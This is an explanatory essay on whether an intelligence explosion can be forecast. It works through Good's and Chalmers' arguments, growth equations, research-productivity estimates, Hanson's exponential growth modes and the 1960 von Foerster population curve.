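# Can an intelligence explosion be forecast? Growth curves, doubling times and the economics of self-improving AI

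## What is an intelligence explosion, and what would it take to forecast one?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which artificial intelligence improves artificial intelligence so effectively that progress keeps speeding up. The idea dates from 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person would also be better than any person at building machines. Many writers call the same event "the singularity", though that word has looser meanings too. For decades, people discussed the idea mostly outside universities. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that by 2026 leading AI companies were talking about having one AI system do more and more of the work of building its successor, and that economists had begun writing equations for the process. Anyone trying to forecast an explosion would rely mainly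 on those equations and the long record of economic growth.

### Good's argument and its gap

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, held that human survival depends on building an "ultraintelligent machine" early. By this Good meant a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. The argument for an explosion is short:

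1. People build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine designs better machines than people can.
3. Those machines are better designers in their turn, and design better ones still.
4. The sequence runs on, and human intelligence falls far behind.

The steps in Good's argument don't guarantee the explosion he thought would "unquestionably" follow, because they don't fix the size of each improvement. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) identified the missing premise, which he called the "proportionality thesis": an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose instead that a 10 per cent gain in intelligence lets the next machine gain only 5 per cent, the one after that 2.5 per cent, and so on. Every machine still designs a better one, as Good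 imagined, but none is ever more than about 21 per cent above the starting point.

Chalmers thinks the argument survives in a more modest form, in which the thesis needs to hold only for a limited number of steps, say a hundred, that together add up to superintelligence. Whether it does is an empirical question. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) recasts it as a question about returns on investment, or how much further improvement an AI gets from reinvesting the improvements it has already made. If the returns are poor, the process stalls. If they resemble those of the present world economy, growth speeds up gradually as AI takes over more of the work. Yudkowsky argues for a much sharper acceleration, because people have never been able to spend the proceeds of their inventions on bigger or faster brains, whereas an AI could buy more hardware and rewrite its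 own algorithms. This is a reason to expect higher returns than human history would suggest, but not an estimate of how high they would be.

### Doubling times, steady and shrinking

A quantity's doubling time is how long it takes to double. Economists estimate it with the "rule of 70", dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate. An economy that grows at 5 per cent a year doubles in about 14 years. Income per person in the United States has grown at roughly 2 per cent a year for 150 years (Jones 2021, *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*), which means it doubles about every 35 years. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024, so a thousandfold rise takes about 350 years at 2 per cent a year, and 20 years if the doubling time is two years. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) uses these figures to show that even steady exponential growth, where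 the doubling time never changes, is often too slow for what people mean by an explosion. Most models of an explosion therefore have shrinking doubling times.

One equation covers the possibilities:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is the quantity that grows, such as a measure of AI capability, and dA/dt is its growth per unit of time. The constant k sets the pace. The exponent p measures how strongly a larger A speeds up its own growth.

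If p is below 1, doubling A less than doubles the yearly gain. A keeps growing, but its percentage growth rate falls, and each doubling takes longer than the last. If p equals 1, the gain rises in proportion to A and growth is exponential. If p is above 1, doubling A more than doubles the gain, and each doubling takes less time than the last. Each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before it. In the table, the first doubling takes two years in all three cases.

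| | p = 0 | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| Second doubling | 4 years | 2 years | 1 year |
| Third doubling | 8 years | 2 years | 6 months |
| Fourth doubling | 16 years | 2 years | 3 months |
| Total time for ten doublings | 2,046 years | 20 years | just under 4 years |

The last column matches a scenario that Yudkowsky sketched in 1996 and Chalmers quotes. In it, computer speed doubles with every two years of design work. Once the designers are AI programs running on those computers, a doubling of speed lets them do the next two years' work in one year, the following two years' work in six months, and so on. The total time is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … years, which never exceeds 4. The tenth doubling comes about a day and a half before the end of the fourth year, and computer speed in the model becomes infinite at exactly four years. Growth that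 becomes infinite at a finite date is called singular growth.

Ord doubts that anyone in the field takes the infinity literally. An exponential curve often fits the early part of a process that later levels off, and a singular curve can do the same, perhaps over an enormous range of capability. The risk is in assuming that the fit will last. Thorstad cites a well-known 1960 model of world population whose curve reached infinity in 2026, but population growth slowed instead. Some curves also outgrow every exponential without ever reaching infinity, which makes it harder to tell from data which kind of growth is under way.

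### Do ideas get harder to find?

To use the equation somebody has to find p, and the most developed way of doing so comes from the economics of innovation. Many growth models of the early 1990s implied that a larger research effort would make an economy grow faster. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, showed that the record of industrialised countries contradicted them, and proposed a modified model. Its central equation is:

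dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

- A is the stock of ideas, or the level of technology that those ideas support.
- L is the number of researchers.
- δ (delta) is the productivity of each researcher.
- λ (lambda) measures how well research scales when more people work at once. At 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as much. Below 1 they produce less than that, because they duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate.
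- β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. At zero, the next 1 per cent improvement takes as much work as the last one. Above zero, it takes more.

If the number of researchers is fixed, this becomes the earlier equation with p = 1 − β. Any β above zero then makes p less than 1, so growth slows. Technology in rich countries has still improved at a fairly steady rate, which Jones attributes to a growing number of researchers.

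In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) measure how far output per researcher has fallen. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. An earlier draft under the same title (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) describes how they estimated the "effective" number of researchers, by adding up research spending at some forty chip firms and equipment makers and dividing it by the wages of skilled workers. In that draft, output per researcher fell eightfold between 1971 and 2014 with a narrow count of whose spending to include, and 26-fold with a broad one. It has also fallen for crop yields, medical research and the United States economy as a whole, where research effort has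 risen 23-fold since the 1930s without any lasting rise in productivity growth.

When Bloom and colleagues ask whether ideas are getting "harder" to find, they count an idea as a constant *percentage* improvement, and they remark that a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. On that definition, Jones puts β at about 0.2 for Moore's law and about 3 for the American economy, taking λ as 1. To keep the growth rate steady while technology doubles, the research workforce must grow to 2^β times its size, or about 1.15 times for chips and 8 times for the economy. Because β varies so much between fields, a forecaster who borrows the wrong one will get the wrong answer about AI.

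Thorstad considers the falling productivity of research a main reason to doubt that an explosion will happen. It is a good reason if the supply of researchers stays fixed or grows slowly. In Good's scenario, though, the technology being improved is also the research workforce, so L rises along with A. The outcome, and much of what recent models predict, then depends on whether the number of researchers grows fast enough to make up for new ideas becoming harder to find.

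### Substitutes, complements and the scarcest input

The exponents in Jones's equation are what economists call elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1 per cent change in one input while the other inputs stay the same. If λ is 0.5, then 1 per cent more researchers produce about half a per cent more new ideas, and doubling the number of new ideas takes four times as many researchers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) builds its whole analysis from elasticities, multiplying them around each feedback loop and then adding the results for all the loops. A total above 1 means that AI progress speeds up, as p above 1 does in the simple equation.

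They also stress that an elasticity can change as growth proceeds. Research on AI takes researchers, human or artificial, and it takes computers on which to try out their ideas. If one of these multiplies and the other does not, the result depends on how well the plentiful input can stand in for the scarce one. The usual tool for describing this is the constant-elasticity-of-substitution function, or CES function:

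Y = [aX^ρ + (1 − a)Z^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the output, X and Z are the inputs, and a is the weight on X. The substitution parameter ρ (rho) can take any value up to 1, with zero as a limiting case. The "constant elasticity" in the name is 1/(1 − ρ), which measures how readily producers can swap one input for the other.

A bakery has inputs of both kinds. Butter and margarine are close substitutes, with ρ near 1. If the bakery starts with equal amounts and then gets a hundred times as much margarine but no more butter, it has about fifty times as much fat to bake with. Bakers and ovens are complements, with ρ below zero. With ρ = −1 and equal weights, a hundred times as many bakers using the same ovens produce not quite twice as much bread, and no number of bakers can more than double the original output. At ρ = 0, the same hundredfold increase gives ten times as much bread.

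If AI labour can substitute for computing power, many AI researchers can keep progress accelerating on a fixed stock of machines. But if they need computing power as bakers need ovens, the acceleration stalls, however clever they are. Charles Jones draws a similar lesson for the whole economy from work with Philippe Aghion and Ben Jones, summarised on the page *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*: growth may be limited by whatever is essential and hard to improve, even if everything else improves quickly.

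### What exactly would the forecast be about?

People who disagree about an intelligence explosion are often forecasting different things, and even whether one will happen depends on the definition. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for AI capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. They use "self-sustaining acceleration" for AI progress that speeds up without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. AI progress could easily be a self-sustaining acceleration without being an intelligence explosion.

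Predicted dates have a poor record. According to Chalmers, Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and Yudkowsky, in 1996, expected a singularity by 2021. Yudkowsky later listed the date among the things people probably cannot know in advance. The growth equation is little help in predicting a date because it describes a feedback loop that is already running, not when the loop begins.

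The speed of growth and the total growth before it levels off are separate matters. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff "fast" if it lasted minutes, hours or days and "moderate" if it lasted months or years. In one of Bostrom's models, as Thorstad reports it, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and grows a thousandfold in under 18 months. A process could start at that pace but stop after two doublings, well short of superintelligence, which Chalmers defines as a machine as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

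A forecaster also has to choose which quantity to forecast, because AI capability and world product (the value of everything the world economy produces in a year) need not move together. Yudkowsky cites a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which software copies of human brains do the work and the economy doubles within months, though no one in the model is smarter than a human. Cunningham and colleagues consider the reverse case, in which AI rapidly gets better at the narrow job of improving AI while its usefulness elsewhere lags.

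Intelligence has no agreed unit. Chalmers concedes that if the argument for an explosion works on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some other scale, perhaps a logarithmic one. Recent models mostly avoid this problem by tracking the efficiency of AI software, meaning how little computing power it needs for a given task. Ord points out that such models describe an explosion in efficiency, or in the amount of AI labour available, but leave out gains in how clever the AI is.

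### Forecasting from the record and from the mechanism

A forecaster can take the outside view, predicting from how similar cases went in the past, or the inside view, predicting from how the case at hand works. The two can give very different predictions, as in the case of the first nuclear reactor, which Yudkowsky describes. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team at the University of Chicago pulled a control rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite bricks a little at a time. After each pull, the neutron count rose and then levelled off, so a forecaster taking the outside view would have expected another plateau. Fermi understood how neutrons behave inside uranium, and before the next pull he announced that this time the count would keep climbing. It did, doubling every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down.

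Yudkowsky wants forecasts of an intelligence explosion to rest on underlying mechanisms in the same way, but he concedes that nobody understands how intelligence works as well as Fermi understood uranium. This gap in understanding is evident in β, which is 0.2 in one field and 3 in another, and small errors in an exponent grow large over ten doublings. The outside view doesn't require such knowledge, but forecasters who use it must decide which past cases are similar enough to count. The longest available record is that of the world economy, in which Hanson sees a handful of eras of steady growth with abrupt jumps between them.

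## Does economic history point to another jump in growth?

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) fitted curves to two million years of estimated world product and found that a few eras of steady exponential growth, or "growth modes", describe the record well. According to the revised text of May 2000, if the pattern continues, the world economy may be doubling about every two weeks within a century, compared with about every 15 years at the time. This is an outside-view forecast, based on the past record and the assumption that the next jump, if one comes, will resemble the earlier ones, rather than on a theory of AI.

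### Two million years of world product

Earlier researchers had mostly modelled population. Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* credits Hanson as the first to study economic output over such a long period. Most of Hanson's figures come from the economic historian Brad DeLong (1998), who turned old population estimates into estimates of world product. This is fairly reasonable for most of history, because until a few centuries ago extra output mainly fed more people and left each of them about as poor as before, so total output moved with population. Hanson measures world product as the number of people it could keep alive at subsistence level.

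For the time before 10,000 BC, DeLong had relied on one source from 1960. Hanson replaced its figures with two newer estimates, of about 10,000 people in 2 million BC and about half a million in 750,000 BC. The series has 54 points, but only those two and the estimate of about 4 million people in 10,000 BC cover more than 99 per cent of the period. These three points imply that the population doubled between eight and nine times during the hunting era, or about once every 230,000 years on average.

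The modern part of the series depends on a large judgement call. DeLong estimated that three-quarters of today's spending goes on kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800, and "somewhat arbitrarily" multiplied the growth in output per person since then by four. This adds two doublings to the industrial era. DeLong also published figures without the adjustment, but Hanson used DeLong's preferred series, which includes it.

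Hanson's first model adds four exponential curves. The slowest dominates at the start, and each faster one begins so small that it makes no visible difference until it overtakes the rest. The best fit has an average error of 1.8 per cent. The table's "halvings" column counts how many times the doubling time halved between one mode and the next. The last column counts how many times world product doubled because of that mode. The first row, which Hanson includes only for comparison, shows the growth of the largest animal brains in the fossil record.

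| Mode | Doubling time | Begins to dominate | Halvings | Doublings of world product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – | about 16 (of brain size) |
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 7.2 | 8.7 |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 8.1 | 7.5 |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 1.9 | more than 6.3 |

Hanson can find no natural interpretation for the unnamed mode, in which the economy doubles every 58 years. He suspects that it appears only because the industrial revolution was more gradual than a plain sum of exponentials allows, but the fit is visibly much worse without it.

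### Why farming arrived suddenly and industry slowly

Hanson's second model does without the extra mode by joining the exponentials with the CES function, this time without weights:

C = (x^ρ + y^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here x stands for the old mode and y for the new one. Hanson calls the exponent *a* rather than ρ, and lets it exceed 1, which economists rule out for ordinary inputs because a mixture of two inputs would then be worse than one of them alone. For two ways of running an economy it makes sense, since they can get in each other's way. If each would produce 100 units by itself, the two together produce 200 when ρ is 1, but only about 133 when ρ is 2.4. With three modes, the best fit is:

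| Mode | Doubling time | Begins to dominate | Halvings | Doublings of world product | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 7.3 | 8.9 | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.9 | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 7.2 | more than 9.2 | 0.094 |

Farming's high ρ means it mostly replaced hunting. Hanson finds this reasonable, because the two competed for the same land and labour. Industry's very low ρ means it mostly complemented what came before. Better farming freed workers for industry, and farms often adopted industrial technology.

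The value of ρ also settles how long each changeover takes. In this model the economy's growth rate is a weighted average of the two modes' rates. If w is the weight on the new mode, then

w/(1 − w) = (y/x)^ρ

For w to rise from 10 to 90 per cent, the right-hand side has to grow 81-fold, which takes about 6.34/ρ doublings of the new mode. That is 2.6 doublings for farming, or some 2,400 years, and 67 doublings for industry, or about 425 years. Industry's changeover takes fewer years, but it is far more gradual relative to how fast the new mode grows.

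In this formula, industry becomes the larger of the two terms only in 2020, and nobody has ever seen the world economy double in 6.3 years. On Hanson's account, growth around 2000 was slower than that because the changeover was only about half complete. Consistent with this, the formula gives industry a weight of about 45 per cent in 2000 and the world economy a doubling time of 14 years. But Hanson concedes that much of today's non-farming economy must then belong to the "old" mode, so "industry" can't simply mean factories.

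To explain the modern growth mode, Hanson looked for things that were already growing at the modern rate while the economy was still growing slowly. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world product took around a century to double. The number of engineers in the United States has doubled every 10 years, and the number of "important" discoveries every 20. Hanson takes this as a weak sign that modern growth depends on knowledge spreading through networks of specialists, whereas the older mode relied on seeds and artefacts passing between neighbours.

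The CES fit also implies that world product should be growing by nearly 6 per cent a year in the mid-2020s, since the weight on industry passes one half in 2020. By standard measures, world product has grown by 3 to 4 per cent in most years since 2000, and even an allowance for new goods as generous as DeLong's would add less than one percentage point. The AI researcher Paul Christiano noted the problem in a comment on Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), writing that the slow growth of recent decades is still unexpected under a series of exponentials as Hanson fits it.

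### Working the forecast by hand

Hanson assumes that the size of each jump is a random draw from one unchanging distribution, so the past jumps indicate how large the next might be. In the CES fit, the doubling time halved 7.3, 7.9 and 7.2 times in the three past jumps. Repeating each of these jumps from the current doubling time of 6.3 years would give a next doubling time of 2.1, 1.3 or 2.3 weeks, which Hanson calls "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

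The sum-of-exponentials model gives a much wider range of forecasts than the CES fit. In this model, the industrial economy doubles every 15 years, and there are four past jumps on which to base a forecast. A jump as large as the one to farming would shorten the doubling time to just under three weeks, and one as large as the jump from brains to hunting would shorten it to about five weeks. The two later jumps were much smaller and would give doubling times of one year and four years. The slowest forecast from the sum of exponentials has a doubling time more than 150 times as long as the fastest from the CES fit.

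The data hardly help to choose between the two models. Both have eight adjustable numbers for 54 data points. The CES version has an average error of 1.7 per cent, compared with 1.8 per cent for the other, and its total squared error is 8.5 per cent smaller. Hanson prefers the CES version, apparently mainly because every mode in it has a natural interpretation. That is a fair reason, but the headline forecast of two weeks depends on this choice. Counting the passage from farming to industry as one jump, in which the doubling time halved about seven times, gives a forecast of weeks, but if it is counted as two jumps, of four halvings and then two, a forecast of one to four years must be taken seriously as well.

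Even if the changeover were as gradual as the industrial revolution, it would take only about three years, or 67 doublings of 2.3 weeks each. Hanson plots a new mode that first noticeably affects growth in 2041. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than it did between two million BC and 2040. *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, a 2004 essay by Hanson, gives yearly figures for a similar case. World growth is 6 per cent in 2040 and 8 per cent in 2042, which people might just notice. It then rises to 14, 50 and 150 per cent in successive years, and to 500 per cent in 2046. People who wait for proof before arranging an income that does not depend on wages might therefore wait too long.

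### The date of the next jump

To get a date, Hanson assumes that the number of doublings in a mode is also a draw from a fixed distribution. If industry lasts for as many doublings of world product as one of the earlier modes did, it ends on one of these dates:

| Industry lasts for as many doublings as | Sum of exponentials | CES |
|---|---|---|
| an earlier mode of world product | 1963, 2032 or 2066 | 1976 or 1996 |
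| the growth of animal brains | 2162 | 2072 |

Three of these dates had already passed when Hanson wrote, including both CES dates that come from human history. In Hanson's preferred model, industry had already doubled the world economy more times than either hunting or farming had, although it had not yet fully arrived. Hanson therefore counts only the doublings of the industrial term, starting in 2020, when it becomes the larger term. Seven and a half to nine doublings of 6.3 years each then give 2067 or 2075, and the comparison with brains gives 2120. Nothing in the data supports choosing this rule over the first one, and the fact that its dates are still in the future is a poor reason to trust it.

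As a check, Hanson refitted both models to the data up to 1900 and used them to predict growth in the twentieth century. World product grew 37-fold, while the sum of exponentials predicted 35-fold growth and the CES model predicted 22-fold. The CES model's industrial doubling time was almost exactly right, at 6.4 years instead of 6.3, but it predicted that industry would become dominant around 2060 instead of 2020. Hanson concludes that the method is better at estimating growth rates than dates.

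The test is less demanding than it looks. By 1900 the industrial revolution was well over a century old, so the models only had to continue a change that was already in the data. Forecasting a new mode before it begins is much harder, and Hanson's figures allow a rough test of that too. A forecaster in 1600 who knew that farming doubled the economy every 909 years, and that the two earlier jumps had involved 7.3 and 7.9 halvings of the doubling time, would have predicted a doubling time of four to six years for the next mode. This is near the 6.3 years of the CES fit, but two and a half to four times too fast compared with the observed 15 years. The forecaster would also have expected farming to last for 8.9 doublings, as hunting did, and so to remain dominant until about AD 3200. That date is wrong by more than a thousand years, which is only a little over one doubling at farming's pace.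 At the present pace, one doubling takes 15 or 20 years.

### How the forecast has changed

Before giving the two-week figure, Hanson wrote in a June 1998 mailing-list post, *Long-Run Growth Trends*, that the economy might move within about 50 years to a growth mode with a doubling time between one month and four years. In a March 2000 post titled *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, Hanson said of the paper, "I basically predict a 'singularity' in the next century".

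The text of May 2000 opens with a notice that a substantially newer version, of October 2000, is available. In the later version, Hanson is more cautious about whether the jump will happen but predicts a faster one. The May abstract has a doubling time measured in weeks. In the later abstract of *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, the record only "weakly suggests" a new mode, but the doubling time is measured in days. The conclusion changed in the same way. In May, Hanson wrote that the world economy "will likely see" a very dramatic change within a century, with a doubling time perhaps as short as two weeks. The later text, as quoted in the Cold Takes blog post *A note on historical economic growth*, has "could see" and "roughly two weeks or less". Both versions give the same basic description of history, with three modes in the CES fit and four terms in the sum.

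The 2004 essay extends the sequence back to the expansion of the universe, in which the distance between galaxies is expected to double every ten billion years. The largest animal brains doubled in size about 300 times faster. With this extra case, Hanson finds that each mode grew 150 to 300 times faster than the one before, and forecasts a new mode with a doubling time of 7 to 16 days, starting within about 70 years. It is hard to see why the distance between galaxies is relevant to economic growth, so including it makes the sample look larger without adding much evidence.

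The best-known statement of the argument is Hanson's 2008 article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, *Economics Of The Singularity*. Hanson uses "singularity" to mean any abrupt change to a much faster mode of growth, so the transitions to farming and industry both count. By his count, the economy doubled nine times under hunting, seven times under farming and ten times so far under industry, which makes the next transition "already overdue". If industry lasts for 16 doublings, as brain growth did, the transition would come around 2075. Past transitions made growth 60 to 250 times faster, and a similar one would cut the economy's doubling time to "somewhere from a week to a month".

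Those last figures are not quite consistent. The article gives the present doubling time as 15 years. Dividing that by 60 gives three months, and dividing it by 250 gives three weeks. To get a range close to Hanson's, one has to start from the six-year doubling time of the CES fit, which the article does not mention. The factor of 60, however, comes from comparing farming with the 15 years that economists have observed. Using the observed figure throughout would make the forecast doubling time two or three times longer.

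Hanson opens the article by saying he expects the future economy to follow "a societal discontinuity more dramatic" than the agricultural and industrial revolutions. On a blog, he called this a bit too bold and printed the sentence from the last draft sent to the magazine. It said the future economy "may" follow a discontinuity "just as dramatic" as those two.

In a later blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson expects a change "within a century or so" to an economy that doubles every month or faster, with the transition taking about five years. The post also compares the model with archaeological evidence. Many researchers had believed that human creativity increased suddenly about 50,000 years ago, which would be an extra jump that doesn't fit Hanson's model. Newer finds suggested a slower development. These were stone-tipped spears 200,000 years older than anyone had thought and a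 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan full of objects typical of much later sites. Hanson counts this as evidence for the model, which predicts that growth sped up smoothly between about 100,000 and 5,000 years ago.

The finds are some evidence against an extra revolution, but they fit poorly with the model fitted in the 2000 paper, in which the transition to farming was sharp and took a couple of thousand years. The blog post describes the two transitions as about equally smooth, while the paper had one sharp and one gradual. If "a sequence of modes" is compatible with both descriptions, the smoothness of the record is a weak test of that idea.

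### What two or three jumps can support

In Hanson's account, world product has made two jumps, from hunting to farming and from farming to industry. His third case, from growing brains to growing human numbers, compares two different quantities, and he admits that brain size does not translate directly into world product. The jump to farming is estimated from very thin prehistoric data. The jump to industry is supposedly still under way, and it amounts to 7.2 halvings only if the industrial economy is really heading for a doubling time of 6.3 years. The forecast relies on the three cases giving similar numbers. Their agreement is striking, but three numbers of this kind could easily agree by accident.

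Garfinkel reviewed the evidence on premodern growth and found the data weak. As far as Garfinkel could tell, the population figures that the economist Michael Kremer used for 10,000 BC to 400 BC go back to one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. DeLong reused the estimates Kremer had used for the years after 10,000 BC, and Hanson took them from DeLong, so the early farming era in the CES fit has the same weakness.

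A tenfold error in the oldest population figure changes the speed forecast by less than a factor of two, because the forecast depends on the logarithm of the population. Suppose that 100,000 people were alive two million years ago instead of 10,000. Counting only from then to 10,000 BC, when there were 4 million, the hunting population would have doubled about every 375,000 years, and growth would have sped up about 410-fold with farming instead of 250-fold. If the next jump were the same size, the new doubling time would be about six days instead of about nine.

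It would matter much more if the hunting era had no steady growth rate at all, which Garfinkel thinks is likely. In a reply to Christiano on the forum page for *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Garfinkel calls Hanson's three exponentials the "neatest alternative" to a history of continuous acceleration, but guesses that human evolution and changes in climate explain most of the rises and falls in population before farming. Farming would then have had no earlier doubling time to shorten, and the sample would lose one of its two jumps.

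Another worry is that Hanson chose the modes after seeing the data. He acknowledges that this description of history treats only a handful of the thousands of large changes in the economy as fundamental. The 2004 essay lists language, fire, writing, cities, the printing press and electricity among those that were not. A change counts only if it raises the growth rate of the whole economy, and Hanson can point out that few innovations do. But this rule doesn't settle the number of jumps, since the industrial revolution is one jump in the CES fit and two in the sum of exponentials. Christiano objects that a model with so many adjustable parameters ought to fit well, so a good fit is weaker evidence for it.

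In the same discussion, David Roodman, who has built a rival model of long-run growth, makes the related complaint that Hanson's paper has no explicit theory of its errors. Any curve fits any data if one may attribute the differences to noise, so a statistician would check whether the errors look like noise, with each one independent of the last. Hanson reports that the main errors in the sum-of-exponentials fit come from fluctuations lasting roughly 500 to 1,500 years, so they are not independent. These errors may reflect plagues and the fall of empires, which no simple growth model would predict, but they still mean that the 54 data points carry less information than 54 independent points would, and that an average error below 2 per cent is weak support for these exact modes.

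### Why would there be another mode?

Even perfect data on two jumps would not show that a third is possible. Hanson's explanation for the past jumps is that a faster mode can't start until the economy reaches a threshold of size, density or technology. Farming may have needed enough hunters living close together, and industry may have needed enough farmers. In another version, a larger economy makes more attempts at finding a new mode. Either would explain why people did not adopt the faster modes sooner, and why each mode lasted for a similar number of doublings. Neither implies that there is another threshold ahead, and Hanson grants that the economy may instead be approaching fundamental limits, in which case no faster mode exists.

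*A note on historical economic growth* also argues that there is no strong reason to think growth modes follow any rule in their timing or speed. It considers Hanson's forecast a reasonable best guess at what to expect if they do. Roodman adds that nobody has a simple theory, written as an equation for how the economy changes from one moment to the next, that would produce growth in separate episodes.

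Under the threshold idea, the next mode, if there is one, should already be growing at its own fast rate on a small scale well before it is visible in the total. Fast growth in one sector is not enough to identify a new mode, because many things grow faster than the economy for a while and almost all of them slow down once the size of the economy limits them. In 2000 Hanson suggested computer hardware, which had been doubling every one to two years for decades. That is fast enough for the slower forecasts from the sum of exponentials, but far slower than a doubling time of two weeks.

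By 2004 Hanson had a more specific candidate for the cause of such a jump, which was machines able to do almost everything people do. Hanson concedes in the essay that a doubling every week or two would be hard to take seriously without some account of how it could happen. Cheaper energy or land would not be enough, because people spend only a small part of their income on either. About 70 per cent of world income pays for human labour, however, and such machines would remove the limit that slow population growth places on the economy. Hanson has modelled an economy of this kind separately. The programmer Hal Finney (2004), who forwarded the essay to a mailing list, wondered how this fit with Hanson's earlier paper *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), which put a possible move to very fast growth about a century and a half away. Finney quoted the paper's conclusion that the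 world takes a long time to absorb even a technology as broadly useful as the computer, and that no single technology was likely to push it quickly into very high growth.

The two papers can be reconciled if machine workers are an exception, a technology so general that it replaces the main input to every industry at once. But that is an inside-view argument, based on how machines would affect the economy rather than on past growth. The growth record suggests roughly how large another jump would be, but the reason to expect one has to come from arguments like this.

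Hanson's conclusion in the May text depends on two explicit conditions, that growth really is a series of exponential modes and that a new transition would resemble the old ones. To readers who find the result absurd, Hanson replies that a forecast of farming or industry made in advance by the same method would have seemed just as absurd. The 2008 article says that only fools would confidently expect every pattern to continue, but that "it strikes me as pretty foolish to ignore the patterns we see". This modest defence seems about right for evidence of this quality. Two past jumps show that the growth rate of the world economy can change by a large factor, but they are too few to show whether the next doubling time would be two weeks or two years, or whether the transition would come in 2070 or 2170.

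Hanson doubts that it matters much in the long run whether the next growth mode doubles the economy every two weeks or every two years. Even with a two-year doubling time, a mode that lasted for twenty doublings, more than any mode so far, would be over in forty years, and physical limits could not be far off. Roodman argues that if jumps of the same size kept coming, the mode after the two-week one would arrive within months and double the economy in a couple of hours, and the one after that would follow almost at once. The result would be singular growth, just as in models where growth speeds up continuously. Garfinkel, Christiano and Roodman disagree about whether the historical record supports separate jumps or continuous acceleration.

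## Did growth jump between eras, or speed up all along?

A rival to Hanson's growth modes uses much of the same data but describes growth as a single accelerating curve rather than separate eras of steady growth. In this account, humanity and its economy grew faster as they became larger, and the farming and industrial revolutions are bumps on the curve. Such a curve reaches infinity at a definite date. The best-known version put that date at Friday 13 November 2026, which has now passed.

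### A curve with a date in it

The curve appeared in *Science* in November 1960, in an article by Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois. They started from a difference between people and other animals. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so their numbers grow more slowly as the bottle fills. People can talk to one another and cooperate, so a larger population might cope better with nature and grow faster. According to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, they gathered 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, and fitted a curve of this kind to them. The result was

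N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the population and t is the year. The yearly growth rate is then 0.99 divided by the number of years left, and each doubling takes about half of the time left. In the growth equation dA/dt = kA^p, this corresponds to a p of almost exactly 2.

The curve had an average error of about 7 per cent, and von Foerster and his colleagues put the uncertainty in the date at five and a half years. They reckoned that Napoleon could have predicted the date to within 30 years. They were not entirely serious, and Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* reported that von Foerster did not really believe the population would become infinite. The table compares the curve with population figures compiled from later sources in Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020).

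| Year | Equation (billions) | Population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 6.9 |
| 2019 | 23 | 7.6 |

For three decades the world had more people than the equation predicted. A bibliography by Stuart Umpleby lists a 1987 note in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms puts population ahead of the curve as late as 1994, halfway to the date. According to *End of the world in 2026?*, population visibly departed from the curve only around 2000. But Coefficient Giving notes that the growth rate peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and has since halved. Someone tracking only total population would have noticed the slowdown about thirty years late.

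### More people, more ideas

The economist Michael Kremer gave the curve a mechanism. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, derived nearly the same equation from two older ideas, that a larger population contains more inventors and that the food supply limits the population. The argument runs in a loop:

1. More people have more ideas. Each person has the same small chance of inventing something, and an invention costs no more to make if a million people use it than if ten do. Technology, A, therefore grows at a rate of gN, where N is the population and g is each person's research productivity.
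2. More ideas mean more food. Output is AN^α, with the amount of land fixed. Since α is below 1, adding people without new technology lowers output per person.
3. More food means more people. When income per person rises above the level at which births match deaths, the population grows until crowding pushes income back down. If α is two-thirds, technology that is 1 per cent better ends up supporting about 3 per cent more people.
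4. More people have more ideas, and the loop begins again.

Together these give

(dN/dt)/N = gN/(1 − α)

so the population's growth rate is proportional to its size.

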